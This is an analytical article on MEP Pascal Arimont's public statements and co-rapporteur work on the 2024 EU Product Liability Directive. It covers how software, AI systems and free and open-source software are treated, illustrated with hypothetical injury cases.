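# Pascal Arimont on software and AI systems as products under EU liability law

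## Arimont's role and his statements in his own name

Pascal Arimont is a Belgian politician who has sat in the European Parliament since 2014. He is the only member elected by Belgium's German-speaking voters, and he belongs to the European People's Party (EPP), the main centre-right group. He was co-rapporteur for the Legal Affairs Committee on the revised Product Liability Directive, the EU law on compensation for harm from defective products. He and Vlad-Marius Botoş, a Romanian liberal from the Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee, drafted Parliament's position and negotiated it with the member states. The result, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 ("the 2024 directive"), treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

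Arimont's own views on software are harder to establish than the content of the law. A rapporteur drafts the text, but it needs the support of other political groups. Parltrack's *2022/0302(COD) Liability for defective products*, an entry in a database of EU bills, lists nine other members from six groups alongside the two rapporteurs. The long texts that carry Arimont's name are therefore compromises. His statements in his own name are a few press quotations from between October 2023 and March 2024, most of them a sentence or two long, and one paraphrase by a broadcaster.

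### No-fault liability and the gap in the 1985 directive

In most claims for compensation under national law, the injured person has to prove that somebody was at fault. The first Product Liability Directive, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), removed that requirement for defective products. The claimant has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between the two. EUR-Lex's *Defective products*, the EU's plain-language summary, states explicitly that the claimant does not have to prove negligence. A product is defective when it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, given its presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use and the time it went into circulation.

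Suppose a boiler's control software lets it overheat, and a kitchen burns. The owner has to show that the boiler was less safe than people are entitled to expect, that the kitchen burned, and that the boiler's lack of safety caused the fire. It does not matter how carefully the programmers worked.

Producers kept several defences. For example, they escape liability if they prove that the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation, or that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed it. According to the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give a law's reasons, liability without fault was the only adequate way to reach "a fair apportionment of the risks inherent in modern technological production", and fairness also required that a producer could clear himself by proving certain facts. Arimont's argument about balance, four decades later, goes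 back to this idea of fairness.

It remained unclear whether any of this applied to software. Article 2 defined a product as "all movables", which in law are things other than land and buildings, and expressly added electricity. It did not mention software. If a faulty program was part of a machine, the claimant could point to the machine as the movable, but a downloaded program comes with no such object. The mention of electricity can support either side, because it suggests that a product need not be tangible, but also that legislators named intangible things when they wanted to include them. A 1999 amendment, available on EUR-Lex, brought farm products under the directive and left movables and electricity as they were.

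The European Commission evaluated the directive in 2018 and found it effective overall, but legally unclear for software and for products that depend on it, such as smart devices and autonomous vehicles. This finding became one of the grounds for the Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The Commission wrote in the proposal that the new text "confirms" that AI systems are products, so that people harmed by defective AI can claim compensation without proving the manufacturer's fault. The idea of treating AI as a product therefore came from the Commission rather than Arimont, and was in the bill before Parliament had assigned the file to anyone.

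"Confirms" implies that the old rules already covered software, whereas Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, describes the change as extending the concept of a product to intangible things (Wagner (2025), in *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0*). The difference could matter for older software. Someone harmed by an old app can still argue that the 1985 rules covered it, but that argument is harder to make if the new law extends those rules rather than clarifies them. The point is settled for newer products, because Recital 6 of the text that the European Parliament (2024) adopted applies no-fault liability to all movables, "including software", even when they are built into something else.

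### The course of the bill

Most of the dates below come from *New Product Liability Directive*, a page on the bill's progress by the European Parliament's research service. The committee vote counts are in two Agence Europe news reports, *Product liability, MEPs adopt their position* and *Product liability, MEPs give green light to European Parliament/EU Council agreement* (2024). The plenary vote count is in Parliament's press release, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reposted.

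| Date | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September 2022 | The Commission publishes its proposal | |
| June 2023 | The Council, where the member states' governments sit, adopts its position | |
| 9 October 2023 | The two committees adopt the report by Arimont and Botoş | 33 to 2, no abstentions |
| 16 October 2023 | Parliament's plenary confirms the mandate to negotiate | |
| 14 December 2023 | Parliament and Council negotiators reach a provisional deal | |
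| 22 February 2024 | The two committees approve the deal | 40 to 2 |
| 12 March 2024 | Parliament adopts the directive | 543 to 6, 58 abstentions |
| October 2024 | The Council approves it, and both institutions sign | |
| 18 November 2024 | The Official Journal publishes it | |
| 9 December 2026 | The new rules begin to apply | |

As of 5 December 2026, the last of these dates is four days away. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, an article for the German technology site ifun.de, wrote on 1 December that apps, software and AI systems would come under the new law from the 9th, and that consumers would also be able to claim for lost data. Which rules apply depends on when a company places a product on the market, meaning when it first supplies the product in the EU in the course of business. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules, which are unclear about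 software.

### October 2023: the committee vote

Arimont's earliest quoted statement followed the committee vote. In Parliament's press release, which survives as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Better protection for consumers against damages by defective products*, he described the revised directive as an attempt, "like its predecessor", to strike a balance between an effective instrument for victims of defective products and "the legal certainty economic operators ...". He said the law needed revising because digitalisation, the circular economy (reuse, repair and refurbishment) and global value chains were changing the market fast.

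Arimont mentioned neither software nor AI in the quotation. Elsewhere in the release, the press office named AI among the new technologies behind the reform and noted that free open-source software would fall outside the rules. Botoş, quoted directly after Arimont, spoke of a balance "regarding software and the loss and corruption of data".

Arimont was more specific in remarks reported by BRF, the public broadcaster of Belgium's German-speaking community. BRF's short item on the vote is undated but places it on "Monday evening", which fits 9 October. According to BRF, Arimont said that the draft also covered software and artificial intelligence. BRF also reported that, as negotiator, he had considered it important to balance consumer protection with what manufacturers could put into practice.

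This is the nearest he came to describing his own contribution, and it is a journalist's paraphrase with no direct quotation. Here the business side of the balance is practicability, whereas in the press release it was legal certainty. These differ because a rule can be certain and still ruinous to comply with. The remark about software describes the draft but does not show whether Arimont had wanted software included, had accepted it as the Commission's starting point, or had given way to other groups.

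On the day of the vote, the S&D Group wrote in *New liability rules for defective products fit for digital age* that a "right-wing block" had resisted applying the rules to all types of software, stand-alone as well as embedded, and that the S&D had led the opposition to that block. This is a rival group's account, written to claim credit, and a charge against a bloc does not establish what one negotiator in it wanted. Still, it is a reason not to treat the BRF remark as proof that Arimont had pressed for broad coverage. The European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a directive* (2023), the committee report that he and Botoş signed, is better evidence of what he was willing to endorse.

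### December 2023 and February 2024: the deal

When the negotiators reached agreement on 14 December, Arimont gave a statement for the European Parliament's *Deal to better protect consumers from damages caused by defective products*. He spoke of the right balance between an instrument that works for victims and legal certainty for companies in a fast-changing market, and mentioned digitalisation, the circular economy and global value chains. Agence Europe had quoted almost the same sentence from him in October.

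Arimont's December statement reuses a sentence from October and does not reflect the two months of talks in between, although they had changed the text. For example, Parliament had wanted people whose symptoms emerge slowly to be able to claim for up to 30 years in exceptional cases, and the deal set the limit at 25. Arimont may have reused the sentence simply because he believes it, but the repetition means that the December statement adds almost nothing to what October had already shown of his thinking. It again does not mention software or AI by name.

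According to the background note in the same release, fault-based rules in the "upcoming AI Liability Directive" would also protect consumers. The Commission had proposed that directive together with the product liability bill, to ease the burden of proof for people who sue over AI under national fault rules. The product liability deal Arimont praised was therefore one of two planned instruments, and his praise did not imply that he thought no-fault liability for defective products would be enough on its own.

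His next recorded remark came after the committees approved the deal on 22 February 2024, when Agence Europe reported his view that consumers and businesses alike needed a directive "equal to the challenges of the moment". He again referred to both sides of the balance, but the quoted fragment does not identify the challenges.

### March 2024: software, apps and AI

Arimont's first direct quotations about software appeared in two press releases on the day of the plenary vote. In the fuller one, the EPP Group's *Protect consumers from flawed and broken products* (2024), he said, "Software, apps and AI will also be included within the scope of the law," and added that companies would be liable for injuries caused by defects in these products. He called the new framework "future-proof", saying it now takes account of digitalisation, the circular economy and global value chains. He ended by pointing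 to the "careful balance" between the needs of victims and legal certainty.

Arimont made the same points more briefly in Parliament's own release, which IEU Monitoring carries. He said that under the directive, defective software, apps and AI "lead to liability", and added that young digital companies can still innovate. The EPP release also mentions protections for start-ups, but not in its quotation from him. Neither release specifies what the protections are.

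These are his clearest statements on the subject. They show that by March 2024 he publicly supported liability for defective AI on the same terms as for other products, and he called the vote "a great success for the EPP Group". They are also imprecise in places. He told readers that the new directive was enabling injured people throughout Europe to claim compensation, but they had been able to do so since the 1985 directive took effect. The reform widened the range of products and made claims easier. The phrase "lead to liability" also leaves out that liability requires damage and a causal link as well as a defect.

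Arimont calls the law "future-proof" because it now reflects digitalisation. That explains why it suits the present but leaves open how it will suit systems that do not yet exist. Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, who followed the file for the Socialists, had already spoken in October of a win that would "future-proof this legislation".

He also did not argue that no-fault liability was the right regime for AI. In 2022 the Commission had at least pointed to the concrete problem that people harmed by complex products, including AI-enabled ones, struggled to prove their case. In the EPP release, the burden of proof comes up only in a quotation from Andreas Schwab, the group's negotiator in the Internal Market Committee, who stressed that the burden on companies had to stay within reasonable limits. Arimont may not have shared this emphasis, though open disagreement is unlikely in a release from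 their common group.

### What the balance argument covers

From October to March, Arimont made one argument, that the law has to compensate victims effectively and give companies legal certainty. This rules out both leaving software makers free of liability and making them pay for every harm in which their product plays a part. But almost everyone involved held the same position. The Commission's proposal had promised a "fair balance" between manufacturers, injured persons and consumers, and Botoş used the word "balance" in October and again in December. We can therefore infer little from Arimont's argument about where he would draw a contested line.

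Two such lines concern software directly: when the makers of free and open-source software, which anyone may use, change and pass on, should be exempt, and how long a manufacturer is liable for a product that it can still alter through updates. Arimont's quotations address neither. The press office mentioned the open-source exemption in all three of Parliament's releases, so he had an occasion to discuss it each time. Neither these releases nor the EPP's mention software updates, although the Commission's proposal had treated missing updates as a possible defect.

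### The record after the vote

Parliament held no plenary debate on the directive on 12 March 2024, so Arimont could not say more about it there. The agenda in the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024) lists the directive for a vote only, while the AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI systems, was debated the same day. The explanations of vote, short speeches in which members justify how they voted, concerned three other laws. No committee speech by Arimont on the bill has been found, nor any page about it on his website. However, Parliament films its committee meetings, and he may well have spoken at length in them.

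There is no known statement by Arimont on AI liability from 2025 or 2026, when his view would have been most informative. The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025, and on 22 October 2026 the plenary debated whether to bring such rules back. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens called for a new AI liability law, while Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. Kokalari's position is not evidence of Arimont's, because a member who had spent more than a year negotiating liability rules that cover AI, as he had, could think them sufficient or could want the withdrawn rules restored.

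In June 2026 Arimont welcomed new EU rules against sexualised deepfakes, which oblige AI providers to prevent this misuse of their systems. BRF's *Arimont begrüßt EU-Verbot von KI-generierten sexualisierten Deepfakes* reports that he called making such images an attack on society's basic values. His reported comments concern the people who make the images and do not address who should compensate the victims.

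## The committee report on stand-alone software and AI systems

The committee report that the European Parliament (2023) published on 12 October 2023 contains the argument for treating software as a product, which is missing from Arimont's quotations. The report consists of 117 amendments to the Commission's bill and a short explanatory statement. The Commission wrote most of the reasoning about software, and the committees kept it.

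### Why software counts as a product

Recital 12 contains the reasoning. A company can sell a program by itself, and another company may later build it into a device. The program can cause damage when it runs in either case. The Commission therefore concluded that software is a product however people obtain or use it, whether it is on a device or in the cloud. It did not consider source code a product because it regarded it as "pure information". The developer counts as the manufacturer and can therefore be a defendant. The same applies to the provider of an AI system, a term from the AI Act that broadly means the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name.

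The Commission had also put the word "software" into the legal definition of a product. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022), a person harmed by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its provider or from any manufacturer that built it into another product.

The committees added to this in three places. Amendment 5 inserted software, "irrespective of the mode of supply", into Recital 6, which covers the reach of no-fault liability. Amendment 51 extended the definition to raw materials and to movables inter-connected with other things. Amendment 9, the most important of the three, named software-as-a-service in Recital 12. Under that model, customers pay for access to a program that runs on the supplier's computers, without ever receiving a copy.

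That addition makes it very hard for a supplier to argue that a subscription is a service, which the directive does not cover as such, and that it never supplied a product. The Commission's mention of the cloud already weighed against this argument. The wording survived the negotiations. Recital 13 of the enacted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on liability for defective products* (2024), names software-as-a-service and still treats AI providers as manufacturers.

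The negotiators also broadened the exception for source code to cover information in general, so under the final recital the content of e-books and media files is not a product. A dangerous recipe in a cookbook is clearly information, but a chatbot's answer is harder to classify. If a chatbot tells a user to take too much of a medicine, a claimant would stress that running software produced the answer, and a defendant would reply that the answer itself is information. The recital does not settle which of them is right.

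Amendment 9 also treated deployers, meaning those who use an AI system in their work, as manufacturers if they substantially modify the software. A hospital that retrains a purchased diagnostic system on its own patients' data might qualify. The Commission's Article 7 already treated anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control as its manufacturer, so the change was smaller than it looks. The final recital doesn't mention deployers, but the directive keeps the general rule on modification.

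### Concessions to software makers

Other parts of the report favour developers. Under Amendment 9, a court judging whether software was defective should take its producer's original intent into account. Suppose a device maker builds a timer into an infusion pump, where a two-second lag is dangerous. The court should consider that the timer's producer wrote it for kitchen apps, where the same lag is harmless. The committees repeated the point in Amendment 25, using life-sustaining medical devices as the example.

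This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the regime, where defectiveness depends on the safety an average person is entitled to expect. A patient cannot see what a developer had in mind. Amendment 79 also gave the timer firm stronger protection, since it exempts the maker of a component from liability if the defect comes from the design of the larger product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. Recital 13 of the enacted text does not mention original intent.

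In Amendment 98 the committees went further by adding a new defence to the articles, which bind courts more directly than recitals do. A software maker would escape liability if it was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the software on the market, and if another company was liable for the damage. The EU defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. The committees counted partner and linked companies towards these limits so that a large group could not use the defence through a small subsidiary. They said the defence was meant to avoid hampering innovation in the software sector.

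Such an exemption does the victim little harm as long as the other company can pay. But the condition was that somebody else is liable, which a bankrupt device maker still is. The committees did foresee insolvency, and Amendment 84 would have let member states use compensation schemes that take no public money. The European Law Institute had proposed a stronger remedy, compulsory insurance or compensation funds, in a paper that the European Parliament's research service summarised in a May 2023 briefing. A small firm selling its own app directly to users would usually have gained nothing from Amendment 98, since there would be nobody else to sue.

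Under the enacted directive, the exemption is no longer a defence against victims, so an injured person can sue a small software maker like any other. The special protection applies only between companies. A manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree by contract not to recover from that firm what it paid the victim.

### The explanatory statement and the April draft

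The explanatory statement reflects Arimont's views more closely than the amendments do, because he and Botoş wrote it in their own name, as "the Co-Rapporteurs". It contradicts the amendments on two points. The rapporteurs saw no need for the directive to cover lost or corrupted data, because they thought data protection law already dealt with it, but Amendment 68 provides compensation for destroyed data. They also wanted courts to presume a defect only where it was "highly likely" that the product was defective and had caused the damage, but Amendment 96 requires only that both be possible.

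The likely explanation is that the statement dates from the spring. The rapporteurs presented their draft report (PE745.537) on 5 April 2023, and the research service's briefing describes the same two positions, with the same reason for leaving out data. (In the briefing it is the defendant who must show that a defect is "highly likely", presumably a slip for the claimant.)

| | Commission, 2022 | Rapporteurs' draft, April 2023 | Committee report, October 2023 | 2024 directive |
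|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or corrupted data | Covered, unless the use is exclusively professional | Not covered | Covered above €1,000, if the loss is irreversible and the use not professional | Covered with no minimum, unless there is any professional use |
| Psychological harm | Covered if medically recognised | A court-ordered medical expert must confirm it | Covered if medically recognised; a recital requires the court-ordered expert | Covered if medically recognised and certified |
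| Defect or causal link in complex cases | "Likely" | "Highly likely" | "Possible" | "Likely" |

The Socialists claimed credit for the change on proof between April and October. Leitão-Marques gave the example that if parking software malfunctioned, the driver would only have to show that it might have had a defect and caused the accident. The December deal then returned to the Commission's word, "likely". According to the European Parliament's announcement, a court may presume a defect if, among other conditions, the product is "likely to be defective".

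The April draft is the best evidence of what the rapporteurs wanted before they had to find a majority, and it was narrower than the Commission's bill on both damage and proof. Because it was a joint draft, it doesn't show how Arimont's views differed from Botoş's. It is also weaker evidence of their position on stand-alone software. The briefing lists only some of the draft's changes, and none of them concerns stand-alone software. The rapporteurs probably left the Commission's scope alone, since removing a whole class of products would have been the draft's most important change, and the same briefing presents stand-alone software as part of the bill's wider scope. Their explanatory statement mentions embedded software once, as a feature of modern products, but doesn't mention stand-alone software or AI.

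An annex to the committee report lists 28 organisations that gave "the rapporteur" input on the draft. Of these, 22 are companies or trade associations, including Google, Meta, Amazon and the software industry group BSA. Three are government representations and three work for consumers or patients. Parts of the draft match what industry had asked for. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, wanted a cybersecurity weakness to count as a defect only if the product breached mandatory cybersecurity rules, and the rapporteurs adopted that limit. BSA had warned that compensation for lost data could overlap with data protection law, and the rapporteurs gave the same reason for removing it. The rapporteurs, one centre-right and one liberal, could have reached these views on their own, but they removed compensation for data loss even though the European consumer organisation BEUC,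 also on the list, had welcomed it.

### The dispute over stand-alone software

The S&D Group complained about a "right-wing block" because it saw no justification for compensating people for harm from the software in a smart fire alarm but not for harm from a faulty program sold on its own.

Resistance on the right is well documented for one member, Eugen Jurzyca, a Slovak in the European Conservatives and Reformists. Parltrack's *Activities of Eugen JURZYCA related to 2022/0302(COD)* lists the amendments he tabled in May 2023. In Amendment 69 he proposed to exempt stand-alone software and, more broadly, "new innovative software". Amendments 198 and 202 would have limited the definition to software that forms part of another product. Under Amendment 303, a product would not be defective merely because its built-in software had bugs of a type the public should expect.

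The committees kept stand-alone software in their report, and Jurzyca voted against it. All ten EPP members present, including Arimont, voted for the report. Some of them may have resisted earlier, since politicians often vote for compromises they have argued against. But the Socialists named neither Arimont nor his party, and no known document places him in the block that resisted.

The Socialists' part is also easy to overstate, since on scope they mainly stopped the bill from shrinking. Parltrack's *Activities of René REPASI related to 2022/0302(COD)* includes a proposal by one of their negotiators to add "stand alone software" to Recital 6, along with any other software, however people obtain it. The adopted Amendment 5 resembles the part about other software but omits "stand alone software". The Commission's Recital 12 had already covered both.

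Outside Parliament, BusinessEurope's *Product liability and AI liability directives* also argued for covering only embedded software. Failing that, it proposed strict liability for AI software only where the AI Act classes the system as high-risk, so that companies would know in advance which systems exposed them to claims. But the AI Act's classification decides which systems face the strictest safety rules, and a system outside the high-risk class can still injure somebody. Claimants don't have to show that other defective products, such as toasters, are high-risk.

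CCIA Europe (2023), a technology industry association, welcomed the committees' changes but still objected to counting software and AI as products. It had argued in 2022 that software evolves over time and has never caused physical harm in itself. The second point has some merit, because a program can cause physical harm only through a machine or a person. But the same is true of the control software in a boiler, and the 1985 directive already covered the boiler.

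DigitalEurope, another industry group, argued more convincingly that the old rules had coped with over thirty years of technical change and that very few AI lawsuits were under way. The figures that the committees added to Recital 30 support both sides. About 60% of claims over defective products succeeded between 2000 and 2016, which suggests that the law was not failing. However, 53% of rejections were due to problems with proving the defect or its link to the damage, and one would expect these problems to be worst with AI. There may be few AI lawsuits because AI harms few people, or because lawyers turn such cases away.

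The strongest reply to the companies is based on legal certainty, the interest Arimont had weighed on their side. *Product Liability*, a policy brief from the German think tank cep, lists the inclusion of software as one of the bill's advantages because it makes the law clearer. The Centre on Regulation in Europe had pointed out that the old law was odd, since software on a disc was a product but the status of the same software as a download was unclear.

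DOT Europe, which represents online companies, objected to liability for marketplaces, since they have no access to or control over the products that others sell on them. Such liability could affect app stores. The Commission's answer was to make a platform liable only if it leads buyers to think that it, or a trader under its control, is the supplier, and then fails to identify promptly a responsible company in the EU.

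### A dosing app in the cloud

Suppose a woman with diabetes subscribes to an app that recommends insulin doses. The app's AI system runs on the company's servers. One evening it recommends three times the dose she needs. She injects it, spends a week in hospital, and loses that week's pay.

Under the 1985 directive, the claimant's lawyer would first have to argue that a program on a distant server is a movable. The 2024 directive, which applies if the company placed the app on the market after 9 December 2026, makes that argument unnecessary and treats the company as the manufacturer. If the app contained a defective AI component from a firm with twelve employees, Amendment 98 would have prevented her from suing that firm. The directive as enacted allows her to sue both companies.

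Proving her claim is harder, because the company may reply that she entered the wrong meal or that her glucose sensor misread. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the app's logs. Courts also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, as a wildly excessive dose might suggest, or if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.

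Suppose neither shortcut works and no expert can explain how the system arrived at the dose. If the court finds that she faces excessive difficulty in proving her case, the outcome depends on the thresholds in the table. If the evidence suggests a one in three chance that the AI system was at fault, that is possible but not likely. Under the committee report, the court would presume the defect and the company would have to rebut it, but under the enacted law she would probably lose. At 60%, she would probably win under the enacted law and might well have lost under the rapporteurs' April test. These percentages are only illustrative, because the legislators did not define the thresholds numerically and national courts may interpret them differently.

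If she wins, she can recover her medical costs and lost pay, and compensation for pain where national law allows it. If the same fault wiped years of glucose records, she can also claim the cost of restoring them, unless she has a free back-up. She cannot claim for the records if she also used them for work, because the negotiators excluded data with any professional use to limit the number of lawsuits.

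### Harm outside the directive

If the app had instead leaked her records, or charged her more because of her ethnicity, she would have no claim for that alone under the 2024 directive. According to Recital 24, privacy infringements, discrimination and pure economic loss do not by themselves trigger liability. She would have to rely on other law, including national rules that require fault. The AI Liability Directive would have made those fault-based claims easier.

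Recital 9 of the Commission's product liability bill referred to the proposed AI Liability Directive by name. The committees deleted that reference with Amendment 7 and gave no reason. They may have been wary of citing a law that did not yet exist, although they kept references to the AI Act, which was also still a bill. The enacted Recital 9 does not mention the AI Liability Directive either. The Commission's withdrawal of that directive in 2025 left the product liability rules intact and was a loss only for people whose harm those rules do not cover.

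In October 2026 the plenary divided over whether to help them with a new law. Kokalari, who argued then that the AI Act was enough, had voted for the committee report three years earlier. A member can therefore support no-fault liability for defective software and still see no need for a separate AI liability law.

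## Free and open-source software in the proposal, the report and the law

Volunteers write much of the free and open-source software that exists, and companies write it too. The Commission's proposal, the committee report and the 2024 directive all exempt at least some of it from no-fault liability, but the scope of the exemption differs. The difference matters most for companies that give software away for business reasons.

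### From a recital to an article

Under Recital 13 of the European Commission's proposal, the directive should not apply to open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". A recital guides courts but cannot override an article. Supplying software for a price counted as commercial. So did supplying it in return for personal data, unless the supplier used the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability (its ability to work with other programs).

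The articles supported the recital indirectly, because they covered only products placed on the market or put into service and defined both as commercial acts. A volunteer who gave code away could therefore answer a claim by showing that he had never placed it on the market. But manufacturers have to prove this defence, so he might have had to prove it in court. The Council also left the exclusion in a recital.

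The European Parliament's committees wanted to exempt free and open-source software in an article, which would have given developers a binding rule to cite. Amendment 49 in their report added a paragraph to Article 2, which sets the directive's scope. Under that paragraph, the directive would not apply to such software unless the supplier offered it for a price, or for personal data used for more than the three permitted purposes.

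Amendment 49 also changed the test by dropping the words "commercial activity", which left only price and data as criteria. Suppose a company publishes a free, open-source photo editor to attract customers to its paid cloud storage, but charges nothing for the editor and collects no data through it. Under the amendment, the editor falls outside the directive even though the company has a commercial motive.

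The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union kept the article but returned to the Commission's test. Article 2(2) of the 2024 directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial ...". A court can now consider why the company gives the photo editor away, and may find that it does so as part of its business. The law is less generous to companies on this point than the report Arimont co-signed.

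Because of the word "or", a literal reading of Article 2(2) would exempt a company that sells a program written by volunteers, since the volunteers developed it outside any commercial activity. That can't be the intention, because Recital 14 applies the directive to software supplied for a price. A court will probably follow the recital, but the company could argue for the literal reading.

### Where commercial activity begins

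In Amendment 21 the committees tried to define commercial activity. Developing open-source software collaboratively or making it available on an open repository (a public website where developers share code) would not count as placing it on the market. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists would not count as business either. Monetisation or paid updates might indicate commercial activity, unless the money only covered actual costs.

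This fits badly with Amendment 49, which has no exception for covering costs. If a hobbyist charges €3 per download to pay for her server, she is offering the software for a price, so the directive would apply to her under the article. The recital suggests that her activity is not commercial, but it could not have overridden the article.

The amendment is also weak evidence of Arimont's own views. Its sentences on collaborative development and on hobbyists match, almost word for word, an amendment from May 2023 in Parltrack's *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2022/0302(COD)*. Kolaja, a Czech Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens, also proposed treating two other practices as signs of commercial activity, namely charging for technical support and offering a software platform through which the provider earns money from other services. The committees left both out. The explanatory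 statement, where Arimont and Botoş gave their own reasons, does not mention open-source software.

In December 2023 the European Commission suggested moving the discussion of open-source software into a single recital. The result is Recital 14 of the 2024 directive, which keeps some of the committees' points and drops others:

- Developing open-source software, or contributing to it, does not count as making it available on the market.
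- Publishing it on an open repository does not count either, unless that happens in the course of a commercial activity.
- Supply by a non-profit organisation is "in principle" not business-related, with the same exception.
- The directive applies to software supplied for a price, or for personal data used beyond the three permitted purposes.

The law omits the references to paid updates and to covering costs. A hobbyist who charges €3 for a download can still argue that charging so little is not a commercial activity, but can no longer cite the sentence about costs.

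Supply can be commercial even when it is free. The directive's definition of making a product available covers supply "in return for payment or free of charge", and Recital 26 gives products supplied in a sponsoring campaign as an example. Parliament's press office, in a release carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles, had described the exemption as covering "free of charge open-source software", which is too simple for the final law. *Startups welcome the exemption of open source software* (2023), from the lobby group Allied for Startups, is also imprecise in stating that the exemption holds unless the software is "used for commercial purposes". The test is how the developer supplies the software, so a volunteer does not become liable because a bakery does its accounts with the volunteer's spreadsheet program.

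### Open-source components in commercial products

Most people unknowingly use open-source code in products that companies sell. Under the committees' Amendment 13, a manufacturer that chooses to build open-source software into its product can be liable for damage caused by a defect in that software. The developer can't be liable unless it supplied the software to the manufacturer in exchange for money or for personal data used beyond the permitted purposes.

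Recital 15 of the 2024 directive, whose wording comes from the Council, reaches nearly the same result. In its December comments, the European Commission wrote that the Council's wording "explains the same" as the committees'. That is true for volunteers but may not be for companies, because the committees' test was whether the manufacturer had paid for the code, while the test in the enacted recital is whether the developer supplied it outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes a component free of charge in order to sell something else would not have been liable under Amendment 13, but under the enacted text it may be liable together with the manufacturer that used the component.

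Article 8 makes a manufacturer liable for damage caused by any defective component that it integrated into its product. The manufacturer normally has a right to recover money from others who are liable for the same damage, but a volunteer who wrote free code is not liable under the directive, so the manufacturer bears the whole cost. It therefore has a reason to test free code before using it.

### One image library, four outcomes

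Suppose a volunteer writes an image library, code that other programs use to resize and store pictures. A bug in it occasionally saves one picture over another. In the first three variants below, a man uses the library on his home computer and loses ten years of family photographs. In the fourth, a company builds it into a paid app that compares photographs of moles over time. The app compares a woman's mole with the wrong picture and reports no change, and her doctors find the melanoma months late.

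| Variant | Committee report | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Published free on an open repository | Volunteer not liable | Volunteer not liable |
| Published free, with paid support | Probably not liable, but "monetisation" points the other way | Unsettled |
| Supplied in return for user data | Liable, unless the data serve only the three permitted purposes | Same |
| Built into a paid medical app | App company liable, volunteer not | Same |

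Paid support is hard to classify because the volunteer charges for help and not for the library. The 2024 directive does not mention support. If he earns a few hundred euros a year from answering questions, he can plausibly say that publishing the code is still a hobby. If he lives off support contracts, the free library looks like a way to find customers. It is also unclear whether those contracts would make his supply of the library commercial for a user who never bought one. A customer who did buy support may have a separate claim for breach of contract, which the directive does not affect.

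If the volunteer collects crash reports containing personal data and uses them only to close security holes, the library stays outside the directive, but if he sells the data to advertisers, he is a manufacturer with no-fault liability. Using the data to make the pictures sharper also seems to bring him within the directive, since this is not one of the three permitted purposes. That is harsh for a small project, and developers could easily miss it.

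In the medical app example, the woman can claim compensation from the company even if its programmers could not have been expected to find the bug. She still has to show that the app was defective and that the delay harmed her. The company can't avoid liability on the ground that the faulty code was free or that somebody else wrote it.

### Openly released AI models

The 2024 directive treats AI systems as software but has no special rule for AI models that developers release openly. It is uncertain whether such a model counts as free and open-source software. Recital 14 describes software whose source code is openly shared, under licences that let anyone run, study, change and redistribute it. Many developers release only a model's weights, the numbers set during training, and keep the training code and data private. Some licences also forbid certain uses. A model restricted to certain users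 or purposes does not fit the description well, even if it costs nothing.

Suppose a model qualifies as free and open-source software because its developer has published the code and the weights under a fully open licence. If a university releases the model for research and earns nothing from it, the model probably falls outside the directive. If a company sells access to the same model as an online service, the directive covers that service. Someone harmed by the paid version could claim from the company, while someone harmed by a free copy on her own computer might have no such claim.

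It is unsettled whether the exclusion covers a model that a company releases free while earning its money elsewhere, for example by renting out the computers on which customers run it. The company can point out that it charges no price and takes no personal data, the only two examples of commercial supply in Recital 14, and argue that the exclusion would do little for innovation if any business involvement ruled it out. A claimant would answer that free supply can be commercial, and that a model given away to win customers resembles a product given away in a sponsoring campaign. She could also note that the recital gives the benefit of the doubt to non-profit organisations but not to companies.

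The claimant seems to have the better argument where the free model and the paid business are closely linked. The outcome is less certain where the company gains only goodwill or help from outside developers. Amendment 49 would have settled the question in the company's favour. Kolaja's wording on platforms would have helped the claimant, at least where the company earned money through the same platform. The enacted text leaves the question to the courts, which have had no chance to decide it because the new rules do not apply until 9 December 2026.

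The law is clearer when another company builds a product on the model. If a firm adapts a free model into a paid chatbot for people with depression, it is the chatbot's manufacturer and is liable for defects that come from the model. Whether an injured user could also sue the model's developer remains an open question, which matters if the firm that sold the chatbot is bankrupt.

### Innovation and the user with nobody to sue

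All three texts justify the exclusion on the grounds that liability would hamper innovation and research. No-fault liability is a serious threat to volunteers because careful work does not protect them from it. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, but this would not protect volunteers either, because Article 15 of the 2024 directive does not let a contract limit an injured person's claim. In Amendment 12, the committees wrote that the directive should not affect the use of such licences, but the final text omits that sentence.

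The exclusion also had support from outside the software industry. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties criticised the directive as failing to protect people from harm, but its *Product Liability Directive* listed the exclusion as a positive because it lets developers contribute without worrying about liability.

However, innovation alone is too broad a reason for exempting free and open-source software. Eugen Jurzyca's attempt to exempt all stand-alone software, which Parltrack lists, opens with the same appeal to innovation. A start-up selling its first app is also innovating, and the directive makes it liable. The volunteer differs from the start-up because he has no income from the software to pay damages or buy insurance.

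Kolaja also argued in his Amendment 122 that companies often use open-source code in ways its developers never imagined, so only the company that integrates or deploys the code can foresee the harm. This is a good argument for making the app company pay for the late diagnosis, but it does not apply to the man who lost his photographs, because he used the library as the volunteer intended.

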